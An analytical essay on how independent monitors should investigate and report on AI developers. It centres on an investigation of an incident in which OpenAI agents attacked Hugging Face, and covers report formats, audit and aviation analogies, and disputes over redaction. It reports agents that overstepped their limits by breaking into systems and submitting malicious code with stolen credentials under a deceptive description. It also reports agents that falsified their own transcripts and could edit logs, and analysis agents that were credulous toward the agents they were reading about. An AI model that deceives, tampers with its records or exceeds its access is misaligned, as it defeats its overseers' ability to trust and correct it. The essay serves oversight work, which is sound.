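The final evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, a person reading full time at an ordinary speed would need more than 150 years to read them all once.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They searched the whole collection twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people or to warn them. The model picked out relevant passages, explained what was happening in each and rated its importance from one to five. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read some of the original passages themselves.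 But the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team had no time to read and use much of what came from several of the searches.

How fast the investigators could use the model mattered as well as the cost. OpenAI first allowed them 40 million tokens a minute and eventually raised the limit to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, twelve searches would take about 32 hours at the lower limit and just over three at the higher one. An agreement that promises a monitor a computing budget should therefore specify how fast the monitor can use it, and should cover the model's safeguards. The transcripts were full of hacking, so OpenAI's filters against hacking interfered with the analysis until the company provided a version of the model without them.

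Wijk and colleagues call their AI agents "often-unreliable". One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI agents analyzing the incident also tended to take the side of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that wrote this up did not make clear that it was deceptive. Wijk, quoted in The Indian Express, described the AI analysis as "very credulous".

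Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol was the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They still thought the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. A small team with six days could have read a few transcripts carefully or used AI to search all of them unreliably, and only the second approach could show how hundreds of agents had worked together.

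### How to check the AI agents' work

Random sampling is the simplest check, and the investigators used it again on the final set of transcripts. Their AI agents identified who probably wrote 99 of the messages in another sample of 100. This supports the conclusion that the transcripts covered nearly all the agents that mattered, although with a sample of that size the true share could be as low as about 95 per cent. Cases where the AI agents find nothing also need checking. When OpenAI searched again for who wrote the 15 messages from the second visit, it found six in the same transcripts where the investigators had found three.

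Sampling works much less well for rare events. Suppose three of the 1,300 transcripts show an agent plotting against the company's staff. Someone who reads 100 transcripts at random has about a 21 per cent chance of seeing any of them. Wijk and colleagues therefore warn that their searches for deception could have missed a few much clearer cases. A finding that most agents joined the attack is far more reliable than a finding that none of them did some particular thing.

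Another check is to test the AI agents on questions with known answers. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test this method, they hid each known time in turn and predicted it from the others. Across about 139,000 attempts, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours out. The test was easier than the real task because known times tend to come in clusters. OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions, which gave the investigators an outside check.

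Investigators could test searches for misconduct by planting examples in the transcripts and counting how many the model finds. Such tests are needed because the search for falsified transcripts found 96 cases but missed at least one that the investigators already knew about.

Having a second reader also makes it possible to estimate how many cases both readers missed. Suppose one reader finds 60 cases of deception, another finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second reader caught two-thirds of the first reader's cases. If it also caught two-thirds of all cases, there are about 75 in total. The readers found 70 between them, so about five remain undiscovered. This estimate works only if the two readers make different mistakes. If they overlook the same kinds of case, their lists will agree closely and the estimated total will be too low.

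Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the malicious code episode, it suggested that the first agent might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. A person would be a better second reader for any passage that supports a main conclusion, preferably someone who has not seen the AI's summary.

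Using a model from a different developer would also help, especially when the developer's own model is under suspicion. The analysis that Wijk and colleagues describe relied on OpenAI's models. A developer has good reason not to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's servers, but it could let the investigators use an openly available model on its own computers. A weaker model would probably make more errors, and models from different developers may share some flaws, such as accepting claims too readily. Even so, the investigators could focus their limited reading time on the passages where the two models disagreed.

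### Was the investigation independent?

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, objected that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts", The Indian Express reported. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems was better evidence of how serious the incident was. His criticism carries some weight because one of the investigators works for him. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the full two months, but in less depth. The investigators had not seen that report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope. The public therefore got an outside account of what the agents did to another company, but had to rely on OpenAI's account for most of what they did to OpenAI.

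A broader objection is that OpenAI had too much control for the work to be called independent. It set the dates, chose the first transcripts, provided the computing and could remove text. It could also decline to invite the same investigators after the next incident, so those who hope to return have a reason to avoid disputes over wording, even if the company acted in good faith throughout.

Wijk and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They write that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked, and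 consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

The admission helps readers, but they cannot tell which judgement calls it refers to. The investigators also changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback, and this kind of pressure would probably affect emphasis and tone before it affected any number. But they also published facts that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out, including how little of the activity its early datasets had captured. It seems reasonable to trust the findings as the investigators' own, as long as readers remember that OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine.

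Some of these terms have since improved. Under the agreement of November 2026 that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a removal affects its conclusions. The July terms, as Wijk and colleagues describe them, included no such limit on removals. A developer could go further by letting a reviewer who does not need its goodwill, such as a government institute, compare the private and public reports.

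### What air accident investigators do differently

The Indian Express quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, as pointing out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about their intellectual property. She thought AI companies could give outsiders similar access. Aviation is a particularly useful comparison because its investigators, like monitors of AI developers, have to report before they know everything.

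Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. For all but the smallest aircraft, the country that leads an investigation must send a preliminary report to the other countries involved within 30 days of the accident. This report usually gives the established facts and leaves the cause until later. The country leading the investigation must publish the final report as soon as possible, and within 12 months if it can. If it takes longer, it must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident describing its progress and any safety problems it has found.

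A preliminary report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due on 12 August, counting from 13 July. By then the investigators had sent OpenAI a second draft, based on transcripts that covered about 30 per cent of the activity. They could have published the dates, the models known to be involved and the volume of messages, with a warning about the missing transcripts, but they could not yet have explained how the agents organised themselves. Two separate reports would have given the public the basic facts two weeks earlier without rushing the analysis.

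The August report resembles a detailed preliminary report more than a final one. It describes its answers as preliminary, and the investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour. A final report would have to answer that question, but 12 months is a long time to wait in AI. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the newest models will be able to handle tasks eight times as long by then. A deadline of three or four months would be more useful, with a public explanation if the investigators miss it.

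Aviation also has stricter rules about evidence. Annex 13 requires the country where an accident happens to protect the wreckage, and it gives the lead investigator unrestricted control over the wreckage and access to the flight recorders. OpenAI's evidence was less secure in several ways:

- On 6 July, while fixing an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced the system the agents had been using to communicate. This erased messages from the first part of the period in scope, and the investigators had to accept OpenAI's attestation that they had missed no critical steps.
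- OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then agents had gained enough control of the underlying system to edit or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that they had materially changed the record, but could not rule it out.
- About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, although all the examples that the investigators found were small tests.

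A capable AI agent may be able to alter its logs, so a developer should keep a second copy, with accurate times, where its agents cannot reach it. After an incident, the developer should save the messages, instructions and model versions before it repairs anything. It may sometimes have to cut off an attack immediately, but copying a system before wiping it usually takes little effort. Restricting access to the model responsible was a sensible precaution, but OpenAI could still have let the investigators run it under supervision on an isolated computer.

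Aviation investigators rely on companies' expertise without letting them control the findings. In the United States, airlines and manufacturers can help the National Transportation Safety Board gather facts, but the board's own staff write the analysis. OpenAI's researchers gave similarly valuable help when they explained the datasets and repeated the sampling exercise on a larger scale. But OpenAI also had control over the published text, which the board does not give to companies.

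The comparison has limits because air accident investigators have legal powers and decades of experience with aircraft whose designs change slowly. They also seldom have to investigate while the aircraft is still causing damage, whereas OpenAI's agents were still breaking into the company's systems several days after the period that METR and Redwood examined. Much of the aviation model would require legislation, but a developer and a monitor could add a 30-day factual report and rules for preserving evidence to their next contract.

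### METR's proposal for regular root-cause investigations

Just before the investigation, METR published a proposal for AI companies to keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and then investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly, as The Decoder reported.

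Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for possible causes, such as a training run that had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned repairs would reliably address the cause.

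The second part matters most for preventing another incident. If a developer blocks the route that agents used to reach one company, but its training still rewards cheating on impossible tasks, the next model may find another route. The proposal therefore asks for more access than the investigators had in July.

| Access or question in METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | The main model was unavailable |
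| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts with a little over 90 per cent of the agents' message-board activity, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| Find out whether agents would do something worse | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned repairs would work | Out of scope |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data, retraining the model and checking whether its behaviour changes. This could provide much stronger evidence of a cause than reading transcripts, but retraining a large model is expensive. According to Mother Jones, METR added in October 2026 that outsiders running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would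 have.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early investigations could provide basic facts sooner. This resembles aviation's division between preliminary and final reports. It would also have suited the Hugging Face case, where the investigators answered most of the basic factual questions within a month but never had permission to start the fuller investigation.

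Staffing would limit how many incidents outsiders could investigate. METR's Frontier Risk Report listed 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If three people spent two months on each, the work would occupy 22 people, nearly half of METR's staff, for a year. Companies and monitors would have to agree in advance which incidents are serious enough for outsiders to investigate. For example, monitors might investigate any case where an agent breaks into another organisation's systems, and leave a faked test result to the company's own staff unless it is part of a pattern.

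A fixed threshold would also reduce the problem that Wijk and colleagues admitted to. If every developer had to let investigators in after a certain kind of incident, investigators would have less reason to soften their wording, because no developer could avoid scrutiny by keeping them out. A voluntary contract can achieve only some of this, because a company can let it expire.

According to The Indian Express, US Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said he could not be sure the incident was unprecedented, because companies report such events voluntarily. He wants reporting to be mandatory and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a framework for independent oversight. Investigators would learn from mandatory reports that an incident had happened, but they would still need a legal right of access to the transcripts, the models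 and the staff who could explain them.

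## Writing a report that its readers can act on

An investigator with full access to the transcripts, models and staff still has to explain the results to people who had no such access. A director might have only an hour to read about an incident like the Hugging Face attack before a vote. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, advises evaluators to work out first which decision their work will inform, who will make it and which results would change the next step.

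### The nine parts of a finding

Once it knows the decision, the monitor can write up each finding in the same nine parts.

| Part | What the monitor writes | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The developer's exact words, with their source and date | The monitor checked a broader claim |
| Standard | The test that the claim had to pass | The monitor used a stricter test |
| Evidence | What the monitor saw, from which dates, and who chose it | The monitor observed what the company only told it |
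| Finding | One of a few fixed answers, then the main facts | The results mean whatever the reader expected |
| Confidence | High, moderate or low, with the reason | A measurement and a guess deserve equal trust |
| Not checked | Each gap and the reason for it | Silence means approval |
| Severity | What could happen if the problem continues | All the problems are equally urgent |
| Recommendation | An action, its owner, a date and a way to confirm completion | Somebody else is dealing with it |
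| Expiry | The last date to rely on the finding, and any event that ends it sooner | The finding covers next year's system |

Some published reports have left readers open to these mistakes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with new models in spring 2025. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. The paper added human experts' scores, which the model beat on three of the six tests and plausibly matched on the others. This comparison favors the model on one test, because the experts took a harder version, but it gives readers a standard they can understand.

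Details of how a test was run can change the conclusion too. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. SecureBio had not yet published this advice when OpenAI reported its results, but OpenAI's readers still needed a warning that the easier version might hide a difference between the models.

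Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had recalled facts or planned a difficult task. One example with the dangerous details removed would have helped them without giving away the test.

The confidence entry should include a range for any score that comes from a sample. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is 74 to 89 per cent, which is roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions. A second model that scores 87 may therefore be no better. The range covers only the uncertainty from sampling, so if the developer chose the questions or supplied the logs, the monitor has to explain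 the resulting doubt in words.

Severity needs its own entry because a "medium risk" rating can mean either a certain but minor fault or an uncertain but catastrophic one. The possible catastrophe may need action the same day, even if it later turns out to be a false alarm.

After a claim expires, readers should treat it as unchecked. This matters most for unfavourable findings, because a developer could otherwise wait for one to expire and then say its record is clean.

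### "No problem found" and "checked and sound"

Suppose a monitor sends a model 100 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. A model that complies with 3 per cent of such requests would still pass this test about one time in twenty. A monitor that sees no failures in *n* independent attempts can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, it would need about 3,000 refusals in a row. Even that result covers only requests like the ones the monitor sent, and an attacker may think of a different kind.

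The Frontier Model Forum lists treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in developers' safety arguments, and monitors can make the same mistake. To call a claim checked and sound, a monitor must have used a method that would probably have exposed a serious problem if there had been one. Four fixed answers keep the possibilities apart:

- **Supported:** the monitor did enough work to expect to find a serious problem, and the evidence backs the claim.
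- **No problem found:** the monitor did limited work and saw nothing that contradicts the claim.
- **Contradicted:** the evidence shows that the claim is wrong, at least in part.
- **Unable to conclude:** the monitor could not get the evidence it needed.

Financial auditors make a similar distinction between reasonable and limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, though not a guarantee. The auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mostly asking managers questions and checking whether the figures look plausible. The auditor then words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing has come to their attention that suggests the accounts are materially wrong.

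If a company reports £10 million in the bank, an auditor giving limited assurance might ask the finance director about the balance and compare it with last year's. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would normally ask the bank to confirm it. Both may issue a clean report, but only the second would be likely to discover if the money did not exist. An auditor who can't get enough evidence for any opinion issues a disclaimer, which corresponds to "unable to conclude".

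A monitor that has only read a developer's testing policy and interviewed two managers should use the negative wording. Brundage and colleagues likewise call the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels "limited assurance". Readers who are not accountants may not notice how the negative wording differs from a stronger assurance, so the monitor should also describe in plain words how much work it did.

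The positive wording also depends on a good standard. International assurance standards require an auditor to consider whether the criteria are complete and neutral, and the controls that Facebook's managers chose for PwC to test were probably neither. There is no agreed rule in AI for how much testing justifies a positive opinion, so a monitor that gives such an opinion has to describe the testing behind it.

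### A worked example

In this fictional example, an AI developer called Tarn claims that it watches the AI agents its staff use. A monitor has checked the claim, and the first draft of the monitor's report reads: "Tarn has a broadly effective system for monitoring internal AI agents, with some gaps in coverage and timeliness. Tarn should continue to strengthen it." The table below shows the same finding in nine parts.

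| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Automated software monitors every AI agent used inside Tarn, and staff review every serious alert within 24 hours." (Tarn's safety policy, 11 January 2027) |
| Standard | The claim's own words, with "serious" as Tarn's policy defines it |
| Evidence | From 22 to 26 March 2027, the monitor ran a harmless test agent in each of the 12 tools where staff can launch agents. The test agent attempted a forbidden action. Tarn supplied the list of tools and its log of alerts for March |
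| Finding | Contradicted. Nine tools raised an alert and three did not. Those three tools handled 18 per cent of agent tasks in March. Staff reviewed 182 of 214 serious alerts within 24 hours. Of the 32 late reviews, 26 concerned weekend alerts, and the slowest took six days |
| Confidence | High for the missing alerts, because the monitor ran the tests itself. Moderate for the review times, which come from Tarn's log, although the log did contain all nine test alerts |
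| Not checked | Agents that contractors run, because Tarn refused access. Whether an agent could hide from the software, because time ran out. Whether Tarn's list of tools is complete, because this was outside the agreed scope |
| Severity | High. Two of the three unmonitored tools can change software that customers use, so an agent could do serious damage before anyone noticed |
| Recommendation | By 7 May, the head of infrastructure connects the three tools to the monitoring software or blocks agents in them, and the monitor then repeats its test. By 31 May, the head of safety arranges weekend cover, and the log for June shows whether reviews are still late |
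| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if Tarn adds an agent tool or replaces the monitoring software |

The first draft would fit almost any set of facts, so Tarn could neither dispute it nor tell when the company had fixed the problem. The table also shows when a monitor has done too little work. If the monitor had only read Tarn's policy, it could have listed only that policy as evidence.

Tarn's directors need a shorter version:

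> **Does Tarn monitor all its AI agents?**
> For the board meeting of 28 April 2027
>
> No, although Tarn has told the public that it monitors every AI agent used inside the company. In March, three of its 12 agent tools failed to raise an alert when the monitor's test agent broke the rules. The monitor is highly confident of this result because it tested every tool itself. Staff ran almost a fifth of their agent tasks in those three tools. Two of them can change software that customers use, so an agent could do serious damage before anyone noticed.
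>
> Staff also reviewed 32 of 214 serious alerts late, mostly at weekends.
>
> The monitor does not know whether Tarn watches the agents that contractors run, because Tarn refused access to them. It did not have time to test whether an agent could hide from the monitoring software, and it did not check for tools missing from Tarn's list.
>
> **The board needs to decide** whether to block agents in the three tools today or allow them to run until the repair deadline of 7 May. The head of infrastructure is responsible for the repair, and the monitor will test it. The head of safety must arrange weekend cover by 31 May.
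>
> This page expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if Tarn adds an agent tool or replaces its monitoring software.

Unlike the longer table, the page gives the directors a choice between accepting the risk for nine days and rejecting it. It leaves out most of the test details but still lists the gaps, including the company's refusal.

A monitor should write both versions from the same set of entries, so that the summary cannot become milder than the finding. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a public database of AI test results. Researchers can see which settings are missing, while other readers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." All the policy specialists interviewed for the paper wanted clear takeaways because policymakers have little time to piece together technical details.

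### How clinical trial boards serve different readers

A data monitoring committee is a group of independent experts, mainly doctors and statisticians, who review the results of a clinical trial while it is running. If the treatment is harming patients, they can recommend stopping the trial early.

The committee agrees on its rules before it sees the data, often including a statistical boundary for stopping. Without one, repeated checks would cause too many false alarms. If a treatment has no effect and the committee tests the data ten times at the usual 5 per cent threshold, it has about a 19 per cent chance of seeing an apparent effect at least once. The boundary sets a stricter threshold at each check to keep the overall risk low.

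The committee usually works from two reports. The open report, which the company funding the trial can read, covers matters such as recruitment and data quality. The closed report compares patients who received the treatment with those who did not, and normally only the committee and the statisticians who prepare the report see it. If the company knew its drug was doing worse, it might be tempted to change the trial. Doctors who saw the comparison might stop enrolling patients because of a difference that later turned out to be due to chance.

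After each meeting, the committee sends a short recommendation to continue, change or stop the trial. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, one trial tested combined hormone therapy on 16,608 women after menopause. On 31 May 2002, its monitoring board recommended stopping the trial about three years early. Breast cancer cases had crossed the boundary set in advance, and a broader index of health outcomes also pointed to harm. The investigators published the main results on 17 July and a detailed analysis of the breast cancers in June 2003. The women in the trial could stop taking the pills before either paper came out.

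A monitor of an AI developer can set rules in the same way. Before testing, it might agree with the company to recommend delaying the release if the model gives usable help with more than two of 200 dangerous requests. Neither side could then decide after seeing the score that three was acceptable. The monitor could send a one-line recommendation on the evening of the test and explain the failures later.

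Numerical rules suit tests that a monitor can repeat and count. They are less useful in an open-ended investigation, where the most important finding may be something nobody thought to define. The monitor can still agree in advance that certain kinds of findings, such as an agent tampering with its own logs, will lead to an immediate warning.

The two fields also restrict different readers. In a trial, the company with money at stake has to wait for the comparison, while an AI developer usually gets the full report and the public gets a summary. Developers need the details to make repairs, so copying the trial rule completely would be a mistake. But a monitor could withhold interim scores from the team preparing the launch, so that nobody adjusts the model to pass the remaining tests.

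### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

The most detailed of the recent standards, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025), covers only the reporting of benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method.) Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the design of the test, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, the human or other comparison, and the interpretation. Under these criteria, developers should report, for example, which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant.

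If publishing a detail would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent third party instead and including that party's statement in the report. They consulted 23 experts in government, industry and research. Their standard assesses only the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test.

Reed and colleagues used this standard to assess the three model reports from spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were at least partly met. No report met the remaining seven, which included a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The reporting on any single test was less complete than these combined totals. For its best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable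 criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so other developers were probably doing worse. All three researchers had helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently, but they invited the companies to challenge the grades. The reports are now old by the standards of AI, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving.

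A broader, more recent survey by Reuel and colleagues suggests that reports still often omit basic information. It covered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, and 96.5 per cent of the distinct results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both outsiders and developers had reported, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

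Reuel and colleagues also found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the documentation they looked for. This figure probably overstates the problem, because they drew much of the documentation from automatically generated summaries, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere. The missing settings are stronger evidence of a problem, because a reader can't repeat a test without them.

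The Canadian and American governments published their own guidance in 2026. The Canadian institute asks evaluators to report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. ISED says evaluators should be as open as they safely can, but give different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the American draft guidance, which has a section on analysing and reporting results. The draft is voluntary, and public comments on it closed on 31 March 2026.

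In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they exclude before they run a test. But the paper does not cover how to interpret results, or how to test safeguards or a model's likelihood of misbehaving. Embedded assessors often have to work on these topics, so advice on scoring multiple-choice questions, for example, will not help Apollo much with its work at OpenAI.

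STREAM's checklist and the Canadian minimum list also have no entry for a finding's severity, who should act on it or when it expires. These omissions make sense for a test score, which does not by itself require action, but an audit finding usually does. Brundage and colleagues come closer to what a monitor needs because they ask auditors to explain their exclusions, state any reservations and recommend repairs. They also want another auditor with the same access to be able to reproduce the key steps.

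The nearest match may be a review of whether a company follows its own safety framework, which is its policy for managing serious risks. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* considers what such a reviewer could disclose and how the findings could guide the release of a model. Finding that a company complied could still mislead readers if the framework is weak, so the reviewer has to state in the report that the framework was the standard.

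### Do fixed formats encourage box-ticking?

A monitor that fills in the same form every quarter may start to do it without thinking. It could mark every confidence entry "moderate" and copy the list of gaps from the previous report. Developers could learn which entries readers look at and neglect everything else. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards can turn into box-ticking that misses real risks, and ISED warns that they can encourage gaming. PwC's assessments of Facebook showed that the danger is real.

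Free-form reports, by contrast, are hard to compare. If a monitor describes a company's safeguards as "reasonable" in March and "maturing" in September, readers can't tell whether they have improved. The Frontier Model Forum observes that outside assessments already have this problem because technical standards are lacking. Brundage and colleagues add that loose standards let companies shop for a favourable opinion and let auditors cut corners.

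In the test results that Reuel and colleagues collected, there were 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the survey's 5 per cent threshold. A reader who doesn't know the test settings can't tell whether one organisation made a mistake or the organisations ran different tests.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that fixed formats help. Many journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a precedent. In a 2012 Cochrane review, Lucy Turner and colleagues compared trials in journals that did and did not endorse the checklist. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. Better journals may also be more likely to endorse a checklist, so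 the benefit could be smaller than it looks. The results give no sign that the checklist made reporting worse.

Fixed headings therefore seem worth having, as long as the monitor is free to choose its methods and what it writes under each heading. AISI considers it an open question how flexible report templates should be. One useful safeguard is a section for important findings that the agreed claims did not cover. In the Hugging Face investigation, the discovery that agents had falsified some of their own transcripts would have belonged there.

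Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If two assessors read the Tarn evidence and one rated the severity high and the other low, the monitor would know its definitions were too vague. It could then revise the format and use both the old and new versions for one report, so readers could still compare the results with earlier ones.

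## Company review, redaction and publication

A monitor usually has to show its report to the developer before anyone else can read it. In the fictional Tarn example, the monitor found that three of the company's 12 agent tools raised no alert when a test agent broke the rules. If Tarn's lawyers changed "three of 12" to "some" before publication, customers would get the kind of vague sentence the nine-part format is meant to prevent.

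### Why developers ask to see drafts

Monitors make mistakes that the company's staff can easily spot. Perhaps Tarn had already retired one of the three tools, and the monitor was working from an old list. An engineer could point this out in minutes, whereas a published error would give Tarn an excuse to dismiss the whole report.

A report may also describe how to get around a safeguard that the company has not yet repaired. Security researchers face the same problem when they find flaws in ordinary software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to repair one before it publishes the details. A monitor could do the same with flaws in an AI developer's safeguards.

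Unredacted drafts need protection too. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers in 2026 stole one of the nonprofit's keys for using public AI models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a developer can reasonably ask how a monitor will store the developer's secrets.

Trade secrets cause the hardest disputes. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, if a developer rewards its model for finishing tasks quickly and the model learns to skip safety checks, the reward scheme is both a trade secret and the cause of the problem. Personal data is much easier to handle, because a monitor can usually remove employees' names and users' conversations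 without affecting its conclusions.

All of this justifies a review, but reviews can take a long time. A draft may pass from engineers to security staff, then to lawyers and press officers, and without a deadline any of them can delay it. If the report is meant to inform a decision about a release, a slow review can do as much damage as a refusal to publish.

Review can also weaken a report without changing its conclusion. If Tarn removed the fact that two of the unmonitored tools can change customers' software, the "high" severity rating would stay but look like an overreaction. Monitors may also soften a draft before the company sees it. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so. Readers cannot detect this softening because the monitor never wrote the stronger version.

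### Commenting, correcting, redacting and approving

A contract that lets a developer "review" a report may give the developer any of four powers. The table shows what each would let Tarn do.

| Power | What Tarn can do | How the monitor can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Argue that the three tools handle only minor work | Keep the finding and print Tarn's argument beside it |
| Correct facts | Show from its records that it retired one of the tools in February | Check the records and change the number if they support Tarn |
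| Redact | Remove the names of the three tools | Mark the gap and explain how it affects the finding, if the contract allows this |
| Approve | Withhold permission until the report calls the monitoring "effective" | Accept the change or publish nothing |

Company comments do little harm and often help readers by showing them both sides of a disagreement. Corrections are just as useful if the monitor decides whether it has made an error. Otherwise a company could "correct" a severity rating it disliked. The contract should therefore limit corrections to matters such as dates, quotations, counts and descriptions of systems, and leave judgments of confidence and severity to the monitor.

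A developer's power to redact a report can become a power to approve it if the contract defines confidential information broadly. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely ask their business partners for such terms, but nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is confidential. If the definition also covers conclusions that depend on confidential facts, the developer can block most of the report without claiming a right to approve it.

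A consent clause of this kind delayed a medical study for years. In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper alternatives. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. She found that the drugs were equivalent. Boots, which had taken over the company, disputed her methods, and in January 1995 she withdrew her paper less than two weeks before a leading medical journal was due to print it. The paper appeared in April 1997. Even if Boots believed its criticisms, a right to comment would have let it publish them alongside her results.

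Some outside testers have even less control because the developer publishes their results for them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in its own system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, "where possible and relevant". This puts the findings where people will look for them, but OpenAI decides what is relevant. Unless the tester also publishes an account of the test, readers have only the company's.

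### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person familiar with the talks said that by 8 October, Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators appeared to have evolved.

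Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship with it.

OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

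The account depends on anonymous sources, who may have wanted to help one side in the talks. But neither company's reply directly contradicts it. Anthropic disputed only that the description applied to all its discussions, and it still wanted approval rights over some firms' reports. OpenAI ruled out approval of the "full text", which is compatible with wanting a veto over particular passages.

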